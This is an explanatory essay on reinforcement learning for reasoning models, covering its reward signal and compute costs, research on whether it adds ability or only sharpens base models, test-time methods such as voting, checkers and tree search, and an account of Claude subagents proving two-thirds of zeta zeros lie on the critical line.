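Training on existing text gives the model a correction at every token, because the text shows what came next. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single right-or-wrong mark. That mark carries at most one bit of information, when both outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits on average when the pass rate is 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

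A small amount of information can still have a large effect. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on 5.3 million right-or-wrong marks, which amount to less than 0.7 megabytes. Each mark also concerns exactly what the developers want to improve, while much of the information in ordinary text concerns details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. Very little information may be enough when the model already has useful methods and only has to use them more often, but teaching it something it lacks could take far more.

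### What the gains cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compares the effect of more training with the effect of letting a model write more while answering. His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Using a hundred times as much computation to answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

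Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these data are too thin for a firm conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis, and the data included few points for estimating a slope. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. The figure of 10,000 is best taken as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on one mathematics exam.

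Ord also argues, independently of the slope, that the early gains took little extra computation because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as the base model's training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times what the base model's training used, an increase of only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, or by a factor of 5.5.

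Most companies have published little about how much computation they use for reinforcement learning, and they treat most such figures as confidential. DeepSeek has published its computing hours, and Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computation used for its base model. They also report that reinforcement learning computation rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for training its base model. Ord estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point, and that after one more tenfold increase, further gains would no longer come from small additions to total computation.

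Ord's remaining concern is the cost of using the models. In one early comparison, reinforcement learning improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from enabling the model to work usefully for about 30 times longer. That longer work adds to the cost of every answer, whereas the developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that these tasks are expensive at first.

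But Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, close to the figures Genewein and colleagues cite. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score, at roughly a third of the cost. Part of the fall in price may come from small models that imitate larger ones and do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Epoch AI also expects that below some size a model cannot be a capable general agent, however it is trained, which would eventually slow the fall.

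## Whether this training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score. The model may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to solve most of the problems that R1-Zero now solves, but only occasionally, and training made it do so reliably. Researchers call this second effect sharpening. If sharpening is all that happens, training can only make a model more likely to give answers that its base model already gives occasionally.

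Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate new ability from improved reliability by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when each had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

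### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 50% and lowers B to 0%. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 14% | 50% |
| 48 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model almost always solves A within ten attempts and never solves B, so its score stays at 50% even with more attempts. The base model needs many attempts for either problem but eventually solves both.

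The improvement on A can't cause this crossover by itself, because the trained model would have led at every k if B had stayed at 1%. A crossover is therefore a sign that training made some problems harder for the model, though not necessarily impossible. If B had fallen to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would still have scored lower at 256 attempts, with 61% against 96%.

### Results with many attempts

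Yue and colleagues compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 solutions per mathematics problem from each model. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

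They also compared which problems each model solved. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, testing it on new problems from Omni-MATH, a difficult competition set, and on MATH500, an easier one.

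| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Of the six training methods the researchers compared, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. This training often reduces coverage, but not in every run the paper reports at k = 256.

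*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a similar result from a small replication on a newer model, comparing the base model Qwen3-14B with a version trained for 200 steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19 out of 30. A difference of one problem is too small to establish a loss. More importantly, the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model could not solve.

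*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the school mathematics problems that training appeared to fix. When a small model always chose its most probable token, 29 problems changed from wrong to right after training. The base model solved 23.5% of these with one random attempt and all 29 within 64, so none had been out of its reach. Much of the improvement the paper measured also came from learning to present answers in the required format, which is neither new mathematics nor better use of mathematics the model already knew.

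According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), RLVR on one or a few problems is enough to significantly improve a model's mathematical reasoning. One problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it used.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once, so a high pass@k on this exam could come from guessing.

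Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the models' correct answers. They removed the 12 AIME problems, out of 30, that a model could sometimes answer without any working, and the curves looked similar for the other 18. They also read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the school mathematics set, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Programming problems guard better against lucky guesses, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

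These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the standard for a "valid" solution was sometimes loose. For example, the paper includes a base-model solution to an AIME problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The method was sound, but a grader who checked every step would have rejected the solution.

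### Sharpening a model without training it

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, it should be possible to get the same effect from the base model by choosing its outputs differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by raising the probability of each complete solution to a power:

new probability of a solution ∝ (base model's probability)^α.

With α = 4, the value used in the paper, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling uses no training, no problems with known answers and no checker.

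Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 45%, and another leads to two solutions with probabilities of 27.5% each. At α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probability of each opening, which gives more weight to the second (0.55²) than the first (0.45²). Power sampling squares the probability of each complete solution, which gives more weight to the first opening (0.45² = 0.203) than the second (0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151). The first opening leads to the most likely solution.

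Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated the new probabilities. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and uses the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. It makes ten such attempts before moving on to the next block. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the results with one final answer were:

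| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature recovered two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling recovered 87%. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts), while GRPO reduced it. Power sampling beat GRPO in programming, but this is weaker evidence because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. Power sampling needed almost nine times as many tokens per answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

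The method did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME problems with newer Qwen models and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Even on MATH500, the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models. The sampler may have caused some of the failure, since the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

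Another possible reason is that power sampling favors whatever the base model finds likely, which on hard problems may be a popular mistake.

### A few choices in each solution

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where training had made a difference. They ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version and compared the two models' first choices at each token. If these agreed, the base model wrote the next token as usual. If they differed, the program used the trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems, the first choices differed at about 4% of tokens.

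The mixture scored 18.4% with one attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model, so it recovered about 90% of the gain. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% taken from the trained model came to roughly 250 tokens per response. The base model wrote the rest, but each token from the trained model could change everything that followed.

Simply copying the trained model's habits achieved much less. The trained model opened its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the score to 4.5%, perhaps because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. In the successful solutions the researchers examined, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

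Other researchers have found that the differences are concentrated at a few uncertain points. Verma measured how much training had changed each token's probability in short mathematics texts, and found half of the total change in 5% of the tokens, mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in power sampling, which sharpens a base model. It differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a small number of highly uncertain points, which tend to occur close together.

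These findings weaken one of the arguments for pure sharpening. Yue and colleagues measured how well a base model could predict solutions written by its trained version, and found them as predictable as the base model's own more typical solutions. But they used only two problems, and their measure, perplexity, averages over all tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, ten decisive choices that the base model gave a 1% chance each would raise perplexity by less than 5%, even though the base model would have only a one in 10²⁰ chance of making all ten.

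The borrowed tokens do not prove that training adds ability either. They were not the base model's most likely tokens, but it may have produced each of them some of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could not have produced.

### Why rare solutions disappear

GRPO seldom reinforces a rare correct method, because it may appear only once in hundreds of attempts, while a common one appears constantly in the groups GRPO samples. Tan's *Reasoning with RL vs Sampling* describes a proposed remedy that gives less reward to correct solutions the model is already likely to produce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the losses matter most on problems the base model solves only occasionally, because those are the ones where repeated attempts help.

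*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, any training that raises pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, must make some problems harder for the model. The theorem describes a model as a fixed set of strategies. Each attempt uses one strategy, chosen at random, and training raises the probability of strategies that succeed more often on average. Because the probabilities add up to one, making one strategy more likely makes at least one other less likely. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, the problems that depend on the less likely strategy become harder.

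For the curves to cross, the theorem also requires that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's pass@1. Training reduces the weight on all of those strategies, so the hardest problems become even harder for the trained model, and the base model has the higher pass@k once k is large enough.

Without the first assumption, success on one problem can rise without falling on any other. In one of Liu's examples, each of three strategies is the best one for a different problem. Moving weights of 60% and 40% from the first two strategies to the third changes the success rates on the three problems from 96%, 94% and 50% to 96%, 96% and 100%. No rate falls because the third strategy is almost as good as the other two on the problems where they are best.

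Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but much of this follows from the assumptions of Liu's model. Its strategies are fixed from the start, so training can't add new ones or improve old ones. Real language models can also change method partway through a solution. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, mixing tokens from the base and trained models within each solution solved 67.5% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole solution, with the odds set to give the same pass@1, solved 61.5%. The trained model alone solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The lead of token mixing over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not quite. Training had apparently taught the model useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256.

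### Training that reaches new problems

Imitating a stronger model can help a weaker one solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tried. A small model can therefore learn new methods, but ordinary RLVR may not lead it to them.

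*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of training. The researchers first gave a model 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the first model could solve, ten on either side. The first model learned to imitate these solutions and practised with GRPO on a range of problems chosen for its current level. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

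Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. About 60 worked solutions can't have covered the test problems in any detail, so the models must have generalised from them. But a stronger teacher supplied the first correct solutions to the problems the models couldn't solve before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

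Longer training might add ability without a teacher. Supporters of this view cite ProRL, which Verma describes as using more steps, a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Its developers claim that it expands what models can solve. Verma did not test it, and cancelled a planned long run after seeing the results on Qwen3-14B. In the run by Yue and colleagues, coverage fell further as training continued, but that run used one kind of task and no reference model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, although accuracy alone cannot show whether the model gained new ability or became more reliable.

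New abilities could also come from combining old ones. Zhang and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who claim that models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 25% of the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now complete a task it almost always failed before. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model stays as reliable on long tasks as on short ones.

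### From small models to the largest ones

The largest model Yue and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion. Their own 450-step training run produced about 460,000 solutions, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Companies have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, in some cases perhaps as much as on training the base model. A crossover after a short run on a small model is therefore weak evidence about what happens in the largest runs.

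A larger base model knows more and can solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. But it also leaves fewer problems that the base model never solves, so new ability is harder to detect. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce reasoning that their training did not. Leading developers also train models to imitate selected solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1, so comparing their finished models with the base models would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Even a newly solved open problem doesn't show whether training added ability, because we don't know how often the base model would have found the same proof.

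### A million attempts

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program picking tokens at random would write every correct proof if given enough attempts. Saying that the base model could have solved a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts, k. AlphaGo Zero's training clearly added ability, even though its untrained network could in principle have played a perfect game by chance.

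If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts on average, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one solution. The base model of Zhang and colleagues averaged 3,200 tokens per attempt on AIME problems, so a million attempts would take over three billion tokens. Someone would also have to pick out the correct answer. A program could do that for a formal proof, but no one could read a million legal opinions to find the best one. So for almost any user, a trained model that solves the problem 60% of the time has an ability the base model lacked.

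With 256 attempts per problem, a user who can check answers easily and reliably may solve more problems with the base model than with its trained version. When users must rely on the first answer, the gain in pass@1 matters far more than the lost coverage. That gain can make the model outperform an expert even if the base model could already produce every correct answer, but only rarely.

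## Searching among options while answering

Training determines how likely a reasoning model is to solve a problem in one attempt. The user can then raise the chance of success by using more computation. The model can think for longer, or it can write many answers and have a vote or a checker pick one. A program can also build on the best partial solutions, or one copy of the model can direct others.

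### One long chain of thought

A long chain of thought starts from the problem alone and ends in one answer. Along the way, the model can recheck its work and change its approach, as R1-Zero learned to do. Later steps can use earlier results, so this method suits problems that a model has to work through in order.

A program can force a model to keep reasoning. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, the program blocked the ending and added "Wait". Accuracy rose with more forced reasoning, but only to some extent when the program extended the reasoning up to six times.

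The main weakness is the reliance on a single line of reasoning. If the model misreads the problem at the start and never revisits that reading, the extra tokens only build on the mistake. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites researchers who found that accuracy stops rising as the thinking budget grows and therefore recommended drawing several separate answers instead.

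The model can also finish an answer, criticise it and write a new one. Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

(1 − p) × r − p × d,

where p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. With r = 20% and d = 5%, a model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The better the model already is, the less room revision has to help.

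Yang and colleagues tested revision on 60 competition mathematics problems. It raised the number of right answers from 46 to 48 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, and lowered it from 31 to 30 for Qwen3-Next. Revision hurt Flash's performance on tasks it carried out step by step in apps. Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its work after every two steps, compared with 78 without the reviews.

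### Many answers and a vote

Voting takes many separate answers to the same problem and returns the most common one. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it does not work directly on essays or proofs. It is also fast, because the model can write all the answers at once. Eight reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens each take about as much computation as one chain of 80,000, but the user waits only as long as one short chain takes. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) therefore reports the total number of tokens and the length of the longest chain separately.

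More votes help only if the right answer is the model's most common one. In the earlier example, the model answers A 50% of the time, B 30%, and C, the right answer, 20%, so A wins almost every large vote. A perfect checker would pick C as long as it appeared at least once among the answers.

| Answers drawn | Vote returns C (ties broken at random) | Perfect checker finds C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
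| 3 | 16% | 49% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

If a model gave the right answer 20% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer would win nearly every large vote. Bay and Yearick (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026) conclude that accuracy under voting approaches a fixed ceiling, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

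They measured this ceiling on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 256 answers per problem from a small 2024 model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right on 45% of the problems with about 64 answers and barely improved with more, while the share of problems with at least one right answer climbed to 88%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's success came from problems where the mistakes were spread across different wrong answers.

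Stronger models have a smaller gap between how often the vote is right and how often at least one answer is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent contest problems to three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. Even a perfect choice among the 16 would have left more than half of the vote's errors, because in those cases every answer was wrong.

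Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and changed the result only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the vote. Running programs written by the model worked better. Requiring six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and spoiled none, while requiring five corrected 2.8 and spoiled 0.7. A program that runs can still solve the wrong problem, but using programs seems to have led to somewhat different mistakes from reasoning in words.

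Mixing different models might be expected to help for the same reason, but different models often share mistakes. If the errors of n voters have correlation ρ, the voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of 0.39 across nine models used as judges, which makes the nine worth about two. Ma and Zhang found that help from a stronger model could improve the weakest of their three models, but the combination was still less accurate than the stronger model alone.

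### Many answers and a checker

A checker tests each of the same answers, so it can select a right answer however rare it is. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, a perfect checker has a 63% chance of finding a right answer among 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance among 3,000. A vote would almost never select an answer that rare.

Checking also helps when a question has several right answers, because the right answers split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) reports this for questions about cause and effect whose answers a program can verify. For the paper's trained models, voting stopped improving after 16 answers, while selection by the program was still improving at 32.

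A learned checker can also help, but mainly where the model is usually wrong. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), one cut selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. On school mathematics problems where most of the sampled answers were right, the checker chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a vote among the answers.

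Programming problems often come with a few worked examples, which can be used to partly check a solution. Yang and colleagues had five cheap models write three programs for each of 100 problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, each pairing one model with one problem, at least one program was right. Choosing the program that passed the most examples gave 453 right answers. When each model instead read its own three programs and named the best, only 376 were right, fewer than the 419 the models got from a single attempt. Most of that loss came from cases where the model did not return a usable choice. Falling back on the first program in those cases raised the total to 437.

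Checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers are riskier in a large search, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. When the scorer is weak, combining its scores with voting can work better than relying on the scores alone. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scored of 128 answers was more than 10 points less accurate than taking a vote weighted by the scores.

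### Building on partial solutions

When a model makes separate attempts at a problem, each one starts from scratch, even if the previous attempt got nine steps right and failed at the tenth. Tree search builds on promising partial solutions instead. The model proposes several first steps, a scoring function rates them, and the program extends the best ones and drops the others, repeating this process until it reaches a complete solution. AlphaGo Zero searches through possible moves in a similar way.

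A solution with ten steps and five options at each has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, complete paths. A program that keeps only the three best paths after each step has to score just 5 + 9 × 15 = 140 partial ones, but it must keep the right path every time. If the scorer ranks that path in the top three with probability 95% at each step, the program keeps it through all ten steps 60% of the time. At 80% per step, this falls to 11%.

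AlphaGo Zero could learn to judge unfinished Go games from millions of finished ones. A partial proof is harder to score because how promising or clumsy it looks may not show whether it will work. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes functions that score partial answers as expensive and difficult to train, and gives this as one reason many researchers prefer to generate separate answers.

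Evolutionary search, used by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, works on complete solutions, usually programs. It starts with one or more working programs and an automatic score, such as running time. The model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes a change. The new program's score determines whether it joins the collection, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The output is the best program found.

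Search helps because small improvements accumulate. Suppose a better program needs ten changes and the model has a 1% chance of proposing the next useful one. A search that keeps each useful change needs about 1,000 proposals, while getting all ten right at once would take about 10²⁰ attempts. However, the search can keep a change only if it raises the score. If the ten changes help only once they are all in place, the score can't guide the search, which may settle on a program that no single change improves. The search also needs a score for partial success, which a yes-or-no question, such as whether a theorem is true, does not provide.

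### How far extra computation goes

The easiest problems fall first. Success rates vary widely between problems, as they did for Codex, so after many attempts the ones that remain are those the model rarely solves. Under a standard model of this variation, Bay and Yearick show that the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as

n^(−α),

where n is the number of attempts and α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. At α = 1/2, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. At α = 1/4, it takes 16 times as many. Problems that the model can never solve stay unsolved at any n.

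This slow climb has been known since 2024, when Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. That year, Snell and colleagues found that extra computation while answering could let a small model match a much larger one on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Whether this saves money depends on what the larger model costs.

Yang and colleagues made the comparison in dollars, counting every call to the model, including those that judge or criticise. For the 60 mathematics problems, at peak prices in October 2026, it came out as follows:

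| Method | Right answers | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers, then its own choice | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

The stronger model was cheaper and more accurate than voting with the weaker one. At Flash's half-price off-peak rate, voting cost $0.072 per problem, which made it a reasonable choice for someone who could accept more errors. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with one attempt at $0.013 each, leaving little room for extra attempts to help. With so few problems and at most three answers each, the study provides little evidence about large searches, but it does show that extra computation can cost more than using a better model.

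Extra attempts were least useful on the tasks in apps, where the model cannot run several and keep the best because an action such as sending a message can't be undone. Yang and colleagues let models compare plans before acting. With this step, Flash completed 82 of 160 tasks, up from 78, while Opus 5.5 completed 148 without it. Some of the other models did worse because they often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the experiment does not show whether comparing plans would help models that can do it reliably.

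### A lead agent with sixty subagents

The methods described so far repeat or extend one kind of attempt. A lead agent can instead divide a problem among other copies of the model, called subagents, and use their reports to decide what to try next. The AI company Anthropic published unusually full records of such a search in August 2026.

The search concerned the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that all the zeros apart from a well-understood family lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude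 to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner asked it to try again. In this second session, a lead agent launched 60 subagents, two of which never ran because Sumner interrupted them. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude compiled from the logs, says the lead agent did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote each subagent a brief with a target, earlier reports to read, and usually a forecast of the result. Most research briefs also required a test on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false, since any argument that "proved" the hypothesis there too had to be wrong. Subagents saw only their briefs and the files they were told to read.

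The early attempts all failed or led back to a problem at least as hard as the hypothesis. One involved building a mathematical object that could only have positive values in the right places, but many of the values turned out to be negative. About twelve hours later, the lead agent proposed using that failure, because the number of negative values might limit the number of zeros off the line. It gave the idea to a new subagent, labelled E2.

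E2 found that the idea could not work, because the correctly defined number of negative values was always zero in the range it could compute. It then counted positive values instead. The argument uses a matrix computed from the prime numbers. Leaving aside repeated zeros and small corrections, each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue (a number that describes how the matrix stretches space). Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair adds at most one positive eigenvalue and one negative one. If L of N zeros are on the line, there are (N − L)/2 pairs off it, and the number P of positive eigenvalues satisfies

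P ≤ L + (N − L)/2, and therefore L ≥ 2P − N.

The primes show that P is at least three-quarters of N, so at least half the zeros lie on the line. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, E2 took three hours and 34 minutes.

The lead agent replied to the claim with "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent it to three subagents acting as hostile referees. Each had to attack a different step and could not read the others' reports. One looked for a counterexample by placing hundreds of artificial zeros off the line to see whether the method would wrongly count them as on it. The method did not, but this referee found a gap in the written proof and suggested a repair, which a fourth referee made rigorous. Another subagent, which was not allowed to read E2's proof, rederived the part about the primes.

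Sumner then wrote, "Push it to 2/3". The lead agent briefed one subagent to improve the functions used in the calculation and another to find a better way of handling the pairs. The first gained less than one percentage point. The second went against the advice in its brief and found a new inequality. A technical fault ended its run minutes after it saved the proof. The lead agent found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the subagent, which then reached two-thirds. Another subagent independently proved the inequality in under two minutes. Combining the new inequality with the improved functions gave 67.2%.

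By Anthropic's count, two of the 60 subagents supplied the key ideas, 13 contributed other ideas, 30 tried and failed to develop new ones, 13 checked arguments and two helped write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. The unreleased model had no public price, but at the $20 per million that Yang and colleagues list for Opus 5.5, those tokens would cost about $620, excluding the charge for input tokens.

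Anthropic describes Sumner's input as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". This seems to have helped because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. But according to the detailed account, Sumner also refused to let the search stop after a long run of failures, asked for new directions just before the successful one, and set the target of two-thirds. None of this required knowledge of the mathematics, but the search would probably have ended earlier without his input.

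The referees were all copies of the same model, so they might have shared a blind spot. One of them was almost certain of the new inequality but put the chance that the whole two-thirds result was right at only about 40%. The lead agent recommended that a person read the paper next. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper at short notice. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee to write a version that Lean could check. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri has since confirmed the result by a different, more intuitive route and gone further.

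The result also relied heavily on earlier human work, including a published theorem that supplied the essential information about the primes, and it left the original problem open. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. That November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean.

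## Recognising mistakes, and why checking favours some fields

Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. The production–checking gap is the difference between the effort of producing a right answer and the effort of checking a proposed one. When the gap is large, developers can mark millions of training attempts with little effort, and a search can pick out a right answer that the model finds only once in a thousand tries.

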